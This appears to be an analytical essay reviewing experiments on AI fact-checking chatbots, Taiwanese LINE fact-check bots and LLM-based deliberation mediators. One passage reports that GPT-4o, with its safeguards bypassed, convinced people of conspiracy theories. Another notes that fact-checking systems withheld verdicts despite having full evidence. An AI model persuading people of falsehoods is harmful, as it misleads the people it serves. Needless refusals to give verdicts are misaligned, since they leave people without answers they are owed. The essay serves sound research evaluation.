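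On a scale from 0 to 4, the bot group moved an average of 0.35 points towards the truth and the control group 0.10. The paper's first table has these figures the other way round, but that must be a labelling mistake, because the text and the chart both show the larger shift in the bot group. In a separate analysis of the bot group alone, people moved 0.47 points in rounds when they followed the bot and 0.21 in rounds when they didn't, so the group's average can't be as low as 0.10.

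The difference of 0.25 points is about half a standard deviation, the equivalent of one person in four moving a whole step further towards the truth on each statement. The shift was similar for true and false statements and for supporters of different parties, so there is no sign that the bot widened a partisan gap. But participants gave both ratings in the same session, and nobody asked them again later.

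### Facts, style or one more accurate voice

The bot differed from the participant it replaced in several ways at once. It was always right, cited news articles, and wrote in a style chosen for the reader. Someone in the control group might see three wrong answers in a row, which could never happen in the bot group. A stranger who had been told the truth and wrote "this is false, I looked it up" might have influenced people nearly as much as the bot did.

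The experiment can't rule this out, because it had no group with an untailored bot and none with a well-informed person. The title attributes the effect to personalized models, but the experiment only tests whether replacing one ordinary participant with an articulate, correct and personalized bot helps.

Personalization may have mattered less than content. People moved further in rounds when the bot cited outlets from different political sides than when all its sources leaned one way. This fits poorly with the idea of matching sources to a person's taste, although the researchers did not randomize the mix. Personalizing the AI comments on r/changemyview brought no clear gain either. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, also cite a large experiment by Hackenburg and others in which a model's persuasiveness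 depended more on its training and on instructions to include a lot of information than on personalization.

### Whom people chose to follow

In the bot group, 70.2 percent of participants followed the bot at least once, and 54.4 percent of those followed it in all three rounds. The 70.2 percent is by itself little evidence that the bot was popular, because everyone had to pick three of six authors to follow. Someone choosing at random would have a 50 percent chance of following the bot in any one round, and an 87.5 percent chance of following it at least once in three independent rounds. The right benchmark is lower than 87.5 percent, because a follow carried over until the participant cancelled it, so the rounds weren't independent.

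A rate per round would be more useful, and the belief shifts allow a rough estimate. If the bot group's average of 0.35 combines rounds at 0.47 with rounds at 0.21, people followed the bot in about 55 percent of rounds, slightly more than chance. Proma and colleagues found that people followed the bot about as often as control participants followed the most accurate person on their list. So participants seem to have favored accurate answers rather than the bot in particular.

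The researchers claim that the bot also led participants to follow more accurate people. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4 (least accurate), the answers of the people they followed averaged 1.55 in the bot group and 2.02 in the control group.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. To keep the bot's own accuracy from improving the result, the researchers left out the most accurate of the three authors each participant followed. In the bot group this was the bot, if the participant followed it, and in the control group it was the best human. If a control participant follows people who score 1, 2 and 3, where lower is more accurate, the rule drops the 1 and leaves an average of 2.5. If a participant in the bot group follows the bot and two people from the same pool who average 2, the rule drops the bot and leaves an average of 2. The second participant appears to have chosen people who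 are more accurate by half a point, although the people each participant chose average 2.

If people followed the bot in 55 percent of rounds, this example would produce a gap of about 0.27 across all rounds, more than half of the reported 0.47. The actual distortion depends on how the answers were spread, and the spread in this example is a guess. A fairer comparison would leave out the bot and average all the humans each participant followed.

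### ChatGPT as a fact-checker in 2023

Proma's bot had the answers in advance. An earlier experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), tested what happens when the AI has to work them out. In January 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. At the time, ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since withdrawn, and it could not search the web.

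| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The team showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. About half said whether they believed each one, and the others said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some saw ChatGPT's answer underneath, some could click to see it, and some saw a fact-check written by a person. The main measure was discernment:

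discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

ChatGPT's answers did not improve discernment. People who had to see them scored 4.5 points lower than the control group, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 0.9. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly by making people more willing to believe true headlines.

The comparison slightly favors the human fact-checks because they always opened with a clear and correct verdict, while ChatGPT hedged on 15 of the 40 headlines. The team also collected the data for the human condition a year later, at the request of the journal's reviewers. The comparison is better evidence that people benefit from clear, correct verdicts than that they distrust machines.

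People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer asked for it on slightly more than half the headlines. Those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly called them false. The answers may not have caused the belief, because people may have clicked on headlines they already found plausible and then ignored the verdict.

### How a fact-checker that is usually right can lower accuracy

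When ChatGPT committed itself to true or false, it was right 21 times out of 25. Its answers still did damage in two places. Belief in true headlines that it called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. These headlines were a small part of the 40, but they account for most of the fall in discernment:

| Headlines | Number | Change in belief | Effect on the average of all 20 |
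|---|---|---|---|
| True, but ChatGPT said false | 4 of 20 | −12.75 points | −2.55 points |
| False, but ChatGPT was unsure | 2 of 20 | +9.12 points | +0.91 points |

Discernment falls when readers believe fewer true headlines or more false ones, and these two changes account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. The 18 correct verdicts on false headlines did not make up for this because they did not clearly reduce belief in those headlines. Readers may already have doubted most of them.

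The same arithmetic applies to any fact-checker:

net effect = share of verdicts that are right × gain from a right one − share that are wrong × harm from a wrong one

A hypothetical fact-checker that is right 90 percent of the time can still make readers' judgment worse on average. If each right verdict improves their judgment by 1 point, because they mostly knew the answer already, and each wrong one worsens it by 12.75 points, the net effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12.75, or a loss of about 0.4 points per verdict. To break even, each right verdict would have to improve judgment by just over 1.4 points. Whether a fact-checker helps therefore depends as much on whether its right verdicts tell readers something new as on how often it is right.

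### What a newer model changes

Newer models make fewer mistakes, and their correct answers seem to move people more. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans, who could question a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. The chatbot had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, which differed in the outlets they used and the perspective they spoke from. They labeled between 80 and 91 percent of headlines correctly, depending on the version, the experiment and whether the headline was true. In the 2023 test, ChatGPT had recognized 15 percent of the true headlines.

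Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, questioned the chatbot, and rated it again. The average changes in the first experiment were:

| | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| False headlines | −0.78 | +0.45 |

Wrong verdicts still did harm, but correct ones now did about as much good or more. Even if the chatbot had wrongly called one in five true headlines false, the net effect on true headlines would have been a gain of about 0.55 points (0.8 × 0.93 − 0.2 × 0.96). The second experiment gave similar results.

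No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may come from people feeling that they were supposed to change their answer. The headlines were also easier for the chatbots to check than a new rumour would have been, because the false ones came from fact-checking sites, which the chatbots were instructed to cite where possible.

The chatbot's political slant mattered less than one might expect. When participants could choose, 88.8 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64.2 percent of conservatives the right-leaning one. But in the first experiment, where everyone used both, verdicts from either moved people in the same direction. The exception was that people gained less trust in true headlines favouring the other party when the chatbot confirming them also seemed far from their own politics. This slightly limited agreement between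 the camps, but trust still rose.

People often reject good advice from AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on decisions made with AI help, from skin-cancer diagnosis to judging news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. Because the AI was right 77 percent of the time in these datasets, people's reluctance to switch caused more errors than it prevented.

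Berger and colleagues had a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decided when the two disagreed. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. A platform could do this before it publishes a label, but it can't stop someone in a thread from reading Grok's answer before judging the claim themselves.

AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans each talked to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. With its safeguards bypassed, the model was as effective when instructed to raise belief in the theory as when instructed to lower it. Proma's bot moved people towards the truth because its makers had given it accurate information.

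### The evidence matters, and so does its quality

If people follow verdicts whether they are right or wrong, the verdicts need to be right more often. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. An answer was correct only if it matched PolitiFact's choice from six labels, ranging from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so calling a "Mostly false" claim "False" counted as a mistake.

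The team scored the models with macro F1, which averages a model's scores on the six labels and has a maximum of 1. A model scores well on a label if it finds most of the claims that deserve the label and is usually right when it uses it. Ordinary models without outside help scored about 0.1 to 0.3, and models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page.

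The models improved most when given summaries of PolitiFact articles, which software selected for their similarity to the claim. The best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. Scores rose by 233 percent on average, far more than they differed between models. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it.

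That conclusion needs qualifying because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The software included the matching article among the six it supplied 98 percent of the time, so the model mostly had to recognize the right summary and copy its label. A bot that reliably finds existing fact-checks would help a lot of people, since false claims keep coming back. But the 0.90 result does not show how well the model would judge claims that nobody has checked yet. The study also did not measure how the verdicts affected readers.

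The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the gap between a model alone and a model with good evidence has since narrowed, at least on one small test. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model from Anthropic, 63 claims under identical instructions:

| What the model received | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The claim only | 51 of 63 (81%) |
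| The claim and evidence from a simple keyword search | 24 of 63 (38%) |
| The claim and the right evidence | 55 of 63 (87%) |

Compared with giving the model no evidence, the right evidence added only four correct verdicts, while poor evidence removed 27. The pattern was the same but much weaker on a second set of 55 climate claims, where the model scored 69 percent without evidence, 60 percent with poor evidence and 71 percent with the right evidence. The model may have learned some of the answers in training, which would raise its score without evidence. Still, if the search is bad, giving a strong model evidence can be worse than giving it none, so builders should test the search as carefully as the model.

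Good evidence doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced 293 claims through a system built on a small open model. It examined 34 claims that had a definite answer but that the system had labeled as lacking evidence. In 33 of them, the model had the complete evidence. The model gave no verdict on 15 of these, and in the other 18 the system's checking rules overturned a definite verdict. Such caution can be harmful. In the 2023 experiment, people became more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT was unsure about them. In He's experiments, "unverifiable" verdicts lowered trust in false headlines but had inconsistent effects on trust in true ones.

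### Accurate facts that argue for the other side

A bot can also use correct facts to win an argument. Wise and colleagues had 336 people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for cuts, one argued for increases and one stayed neutral, but all three used the same accurate budget information. Participants rated their preferred spending from 1 to 8 before and after exchanging at least six messages with the bot.

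Preferred spending fell by 0.44 points with the bot that argued for cuts and by 0.25 with the neutral bot, and rose by 0.18 with the bot that argued for increases. Only the effect of the bot arguing for increases differed clearly from that of the neutral bot.

The researchers also report a backfire when a bot's values clashed with the participant's. They say that a third of conservatives hardened their position against the bot arguing for cuts and over half of liberals against the bot arguing for increases. This isn't belief backfire, because there was no false claim to correct, only a preference about policy. The ratings also show much less of it than the headline figures suggest:

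| | After the opposing bot | After the neutral bot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives who wanted more spending than before | 12 of 35 (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Liberals who wanted less spending than before | 7 of 62 (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |

Only three more conservatives moved away from the opposing bot's position than moved in the same direction after a neutral chat. Liberals moved away no more often after talking to the opposing bot than after a neutral chat. The "over half" of liberals were 32 people who kept their low rating and argued with the bot, so they resisted it but didn't change their position. But the study lost 178 of its 514 recruits, some to connection errors and others because they stopped early, so it may have missed the people whom the bot annoyed most.

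The experiment is also a weak test of clashing values, because both persuasive bots were instructed to appeal to fiscal conservatism while arguing for different policies. One stressed lower deficits and the other defended essential spending. Participants who moved away from a bot's position were also not always defying it. One conservative agreed enthusiastically when the bot arguing for cuts mentioned that the savings could go to border security, but then wanted more defence spending, the opposite of what the bot was arguing for.

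## Fact-checks in family chats and AI summaries in deliberation

It is harder to block a relative than a stranger on Twitter, and harder to correct one in front of the whole family, for example when a mother posts a false cancer cure. Bots have helped people in Taiwan with this problem since 2017. LINE, the country's main messaging app, reported 21 million users in autumn 2019, in a population of 23 million. Its chats are private and encrypted, so people outside a chat can't attach a warning to a false message, the way Community Notes contributors can on X. Someone in the chat has to post the fact-check or add a bot that will.

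### Forwarding a rumour to Cofacts

Volunteers from g0v, a Taiwanese community of programmers who build free civic software, launched the bot Cofacts in March 2017. The anthropologist Mei-chun Lee, who did fieldwork among them, describes how it works in *Checking Facts by a Bot* (2024). The programmers first connected the bot to Google Search, but the searches returned even more unreliable information. They then recruited volunteers, called editors, to write the answers.

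A user who doubts a message forwards it to the bot, which searches a database of earlier rumours and lists the closest matches. The user picks one, and the bot shows what editors have written about it. Each editor labels the message as containing true information, misinformation or personal opinion, or as unsuitable for fact-checking, and adds an explanation of up to 140 characters with links. If editors disagree, the bot tells the user. The bot then suggests forwarding the answer to the chat where the rumour appeared.

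Lee tried this with a message from a group of her friends. It claimed that California would legalize recreational marijuana the next day, that shops would hide the drug in sweets, and that anyone who took such sweets to Singapore could face the death penalty. The closest match was a nearly identical text about Canada. An editor had marked it as false, explaining that Canadian shops need a permit to sell marijuana and that ordinary supermarkets don't stock food containing it.

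A database suits chat rumours because people often re-edit and reshare them, but as the example shows, matching by wording can bring up a fact-check of a different claim. An answer about Canadian shops doesn't settle what Californian ones may sell. Cofacts lets users choose the match, but they have to notice the difference.

When nothing matches, the message waits on a public website for an editor. About 1,500 people had volunteered by April 2021, but only a few dozen wrote answers regularly. Lee's first answer took her about 20 minutes. In *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, Zhao and Naaman compared Cofacts with two professional fact-checking sites. Cofacts often answered faster, according to Waldron (2023) in *Crowd-sourced fact-checking fights misinformation in Taiwan*.

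Anyone can become an editor, and the team doesn't review answers before the bot sends them. In 2019 someone spammed the answers to one rumour until users voted a better answer to the top. In 2020 the team removed an answer that swore at users instead of checking the claim.

### Auntie Meiyu joins the group

Cofacts was designed for people who already doubt a message. Carol Hsu, a Taiwanese engineer living abroad, wanted to reach those who don't. One night in late 2018, she found more false health tips in her family's LINE group than she could read or check, and stayed up to build a bot called Auntie Meiyu. PTS News' *Programmer Makes App to Verify Validity of Information* gives two typical rumours of this kind, that iced water raises the risk of cancer and that onions help prevent it.

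After a member adds Auntie Meiyu to a group, the bot's server receives the group's messages and compares each one with a database, originally that of Cofacts. According to an explanation on Cofacts, the software finds several similar entries, compares their full texts with the message, and posts the answer to the closest one if it is at least about 80 percent similar. Otherwise the bot posts nothing. Users can also ask it about a message privately. Auntie Meiyu's website now lists the fact-checking organisation MyGoPen as its source for rumours, along with databases of scam phone numbers and suspicious LINE accounts. Cofacts can now join groups too.

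The 80 percent rule can cause both false matches and missed ones. If a 100-character message about California differs from a known rumour about Canada only in a three-character place name, the texts are about 97 percent alike, so Auntie Meiyu would post the Canadian answer without asking anyone. If a relative retells the rumour in her own words, the similarity may fall below 80 percent, and the bot won't reply. A lower threshold would catch more retellings but also interrupt more harmless messages. An LLM could compare meaning instead of wording, but it would make its own mistakes.

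Whoever invites the bot makes a decision for the whole group. In a reply on Cofacts, Hsu wrote that only group members can add or remove the bot and that it keeps no records. A rumour nevertheless claimed that Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, had built Auntie Meiyu to spy on group chats. The Taiwan FactCheck Center, a nonprofit, rated this partly false, because Tang had nothing to do with the bot and it didn't store messages. But a security expert told the centre that such bots do receive what people write, and advised users to add only those from trustworthy organisations. In 2021 the centre debunked another rumour, which accused several fact-checking accounts of eavesdropping.

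### A correction without a quarrel

Young Taiwanese often find it difficult or awkward to confront older relatives in family chats, according to Splice's *At Cofacts in Taiwan, volunteer editors and a time-saving chatbot race*. One editor told Lee that Cofacts let them correct their parents without hurting the parents' feelings: "I only need to forward what the bot says." Calling on Grok may similarly help people on X avoid hostility, since in Caramancion's small study nobody who used it to correct a post received a personal attack.

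The Taiwanese bots Cofacts and Auntie Meiyu differ in whether a relative has to make the correction. A daughter who forwards an answer from Cofacts has still checked her father's message herself, so he may be annoyed with her. Auntie Meiyu replies without any relative having to act, which leaves him nobody in particular to be annoyed with. But everyone in the chat can see the bot's correction, and he may mind that more than a private word from his daughter. If embarrassment explains why corrected Twitter users retweeted worse sources, an audience of relatives could strengthen that effect. The father may be less embarrassed, though, because the family knows that a machine is replying and that it corrects everybody.

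The reports of spared feelings come from people who correct their parents, not from the parents themselves. Lee is more doubtful about the effect on families. She points out that many rumours end with phrases such as "share with your loved ones", and that older people often forward them out of care, which a factual answer doesn't acknowledge. Some people also bring Cofacts into family arguments to strengthen a position they already hold. Taiwanese generations have clashed over same-sex marriage, pensions and nuclear power, and Lee fears that fact-checking could deepen the split if the young use it against their elders. This would be polarization by age rather than by party, though her fieldwork doesn't measure it.

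### Many messages, little evidence of effects

The available figures mostly measure use. By the end of April 2021, almost 180,000 people had sent Cofacts 734,938 messages, or about four each over four years. *The Evolution of Rumors on a Closed Platform during COVID-19* (2021) draws on 210,221 messages that LINE users forwarded to a fact-checking bot between January and July 2020. In a 2022 survey reported by the Taipei Times (2022), 60.6 percent of respondents had confidence in Taiwan's fact-checking groups, but 57.2 percent had never used one.

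Hsu told the Taiwan FactCheck Center that 300,000 people had added Auntie Meiyu as a friend and that it gave about 800,000 responses on an ordinary day. The daily figure is higher than the number of messages Cofacts users forwarded in four years, so it probably includes messages that the server only checked. If so, it is a poor measure of how many corrections families saw.

None of these figures measures whether a bot's answer changed anyone's belief, how often Cofacts users took the answer back to the chat, or whether families argued less. Zhao and Naaman compared the speed, range and accuracy of fact-checks, not their effects on readers. People who forward a message to Cofacts have already begun to doubt it, so even a good result among them would be weak evidence about the effect on the relative who posted it.

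Auntie Meiyu would suit a field experiment like the one Matias ran on Reddit. The software could withhold its fact-check for a random half of the rumours it recognized, and researchers could compare how often members passed the same rumour on or quarrelled about it. But the researchers would have to keep records of private family conversations, which Hsu has promised not to do. Families would also have to consent, and those who agreed might be unusually relaxed about being corrected.

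### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

A fact-check can settle whether onions prevent cancer, but not whether a town should ban cars from its centre. For questions like the second, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, which they described in *Science* in 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate.

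Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, without talking to the others. An LLM reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the software uses these predictions to simulate an election, so people don't have to read every draft. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by Tessler and others, explains that the mediator returns one or a few winners. Members rank these and criticize the best one, and the mediator uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

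A hypothetical group of five shows how an election can find a compromise. Suppose the mediator has drafted three statements, and that the software compares them two at a time:

| Predicted ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Ban cars | Ban cars on market days | No ban |
| Two members | No ban | Ban cars on market days | Ban cars |
| One member | Ban cars on market days | Ban cars | No ban |

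The market-day ban wins although only one member ranks it first, because three of the five members prefer it to a full ban and three prefer it to no ban. But if one opponent of the ban became a supporter, three members would rank the full ban first. It would then beat the market-day ban by three to two and no ban by four to one, however strongly the other members objected. In a group with a clear majority, the minority therefore depends on the drafting, the round of criticism and accurate predictions, which are probably hardest to make for people with unusual views.

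### Preference and convergence

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the UK. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, since a tie would be 50 percent. Views within the groups also often moved closer together during the process.

The preference resembles the result of the Supernotes test, in which people liked an AI's merged Community Note better than the existing ones. In both systems, one model writes many versions and another predicts which one people will approve of, so it is not surprising that people approve of the chosen version. Predicting approval is a useful skill in a mediator, but a statement can please everyone by being vague. Convergence also does not prove that people reasoned their way to a better position, since some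 may have moved simply because they read what the group supposedly thought.

Critics' first concern is what happens to minority views. The 2024 experiments are somewhat reassuring because the successful statements included dissenting opinions instead of just repeating the majority's. The round of criticism also lets dissenters object before the final version. But a statement can include a dissenter's point without giving it any weight. In the town example, it might mention shopkeepers' worries and still recommend a full ban.

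Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, says Habermas didn't argue that deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that searches for the most widely acceptable text may be pursuing the wrong goal. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and voting method already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. These objections are strongest when the disagreement is the important result. A council told only that residents want "balanced traffic measures" wouldn't know that half of them would fight any ban.

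There are ways to keep such disagreement visible. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Pol.is, which groups participants by how they vote and maps where the groups differ, and work by Fish and others on choosing several statements that represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. A mediator could use either alongside its group statement, though decision-makers would get a less convenient answer.

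The participants also never talk to one another, which is why *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure a very controlled form of deliberation. They can criticize the group statement, but they can't ask another participant what she meant or hear how the policy would affect her. This may protect quieter people from being shouted down, and it helps with what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma, the difficulty of combining broad participation, serious deliberation and an equal say for everyone. Tessler and colleagues suggest in their follow-up that separate AI systems, human moderators or a wider programme of events could supply what the mediator leaves out. *Habermolt*, by contrast, explores AI representatives that deliberate for participants, because people still have to read and write under the current procedure. This would reduce the human exchange even further.

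The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either. If all five members wrongly believe that a car ban halved shop sales in a neighbouring town, the machine may put this into the group's statement, and nobody will criticize it. The better the machine is at finding common ground, the more authority such a mistake gains. A separate fact-checker could mark doubtful claims in members' opinions before drafting begins, though the group would then have to trust the fact-checker too.

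### An LLM in the live discussion

Other researchers have put an LLM into the conversation itself. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) compares several kinds of LLM facilitator in groups dividing money between charities. It lists the failures that a facilitator might prevent: agreeing too early, leaving out information that only some members have, and letting a few people do most of the talking.

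One approach is to supply arguments that the group has missed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments from 2024, in which groups of mostly five people chatted for ten minutes about whether to use AI in healthcare. In some groups, a bot called Alex added arguments that nobody had raised. It appeared as an ordinary participant, as a moderator, or openly as an AI moderator. The discussions with the bot covered a wider range of arguments, and labelling it as AI didn't remove the benefit. If the bot's own messages count towards that range, it will widen the range just by posting, so it matters more whether people then discuss its arguments. A ten-minute chat on a mild topic is also an easier test than a family row over pensions.

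Another approach is to draw out facts that members already have. In the experiment in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), each member of a group knew different facts relevant to a shared decision. Groups had no facilitator, a single message at the start, a human facilitator or an LLM facilitator, with about 70 groups in each condition:

| Compared with no facilitator | Additional facts shared | Adjusted p-value |
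|---|---|---|
| Single message | 1.32 | 0.082 |
| Human facilitator | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LLM facilitator | 2.90 | 0.001 |

The LLM also did significantly better than either alternative. Its advantage over no facilitator was 0.61 standard deviations. A single message that cost almost nothing produced nearly half that gain, though the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The extra facts did not significantly improve the groups' final decisions. Members may have needed nearly all the facts before the best option stood out, or they may have shared facts without using them.

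*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that groups made better decisions with an LLM facilitator. Each group had to choose between candidates, and its members knew about different strengths of those candidates. There were 46 groups in each condition, and 56.5 percent chose the best candidate with a facilitator, compared with 32.6 percent without one. The 24-point gap is large, but with so few groups the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 44 points.

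The researchers compared an LLM that helped members individually with one that addressed the group. The group version was best at bringing out information about the right candidate. But in only half of its groups, two or three members ended up able to see all of that candidate's outstanding qualities, so a lot of useful information went unshared. People wrote similar numbers of each kind of message with both versions, which fits the idea that the facilitator helped mainly by getting particular facts into the discussion, not by making people talk more.

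Unlike real discussions, these tasks have a correct answer and give members only true information. *Jarvis* (2026), a test of a voice agent for group conversations, comes closer to the problem of a false claim in the middle of a discussion. The researchers generated a 220-turn conversation about a research paper and planted four false claims in it, along with four mistakes that the speakers corrected themselves. They checked that nothing earlier in the conversation revealed the errors in the four false claims, so an agent had to know the paper to correct them.

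The design tests whether an agent can recognize an error that nobody has debunked before, which Auntie Meiyu cannot do. It also tests whether the agent holds back when a speaker is already correcting himself, since interrupting then would be annoying. But the generated speakers don't get upset, argue back or leave, so it would take an experiment with people to find out whether a family or a committee would put up with such interruptions.
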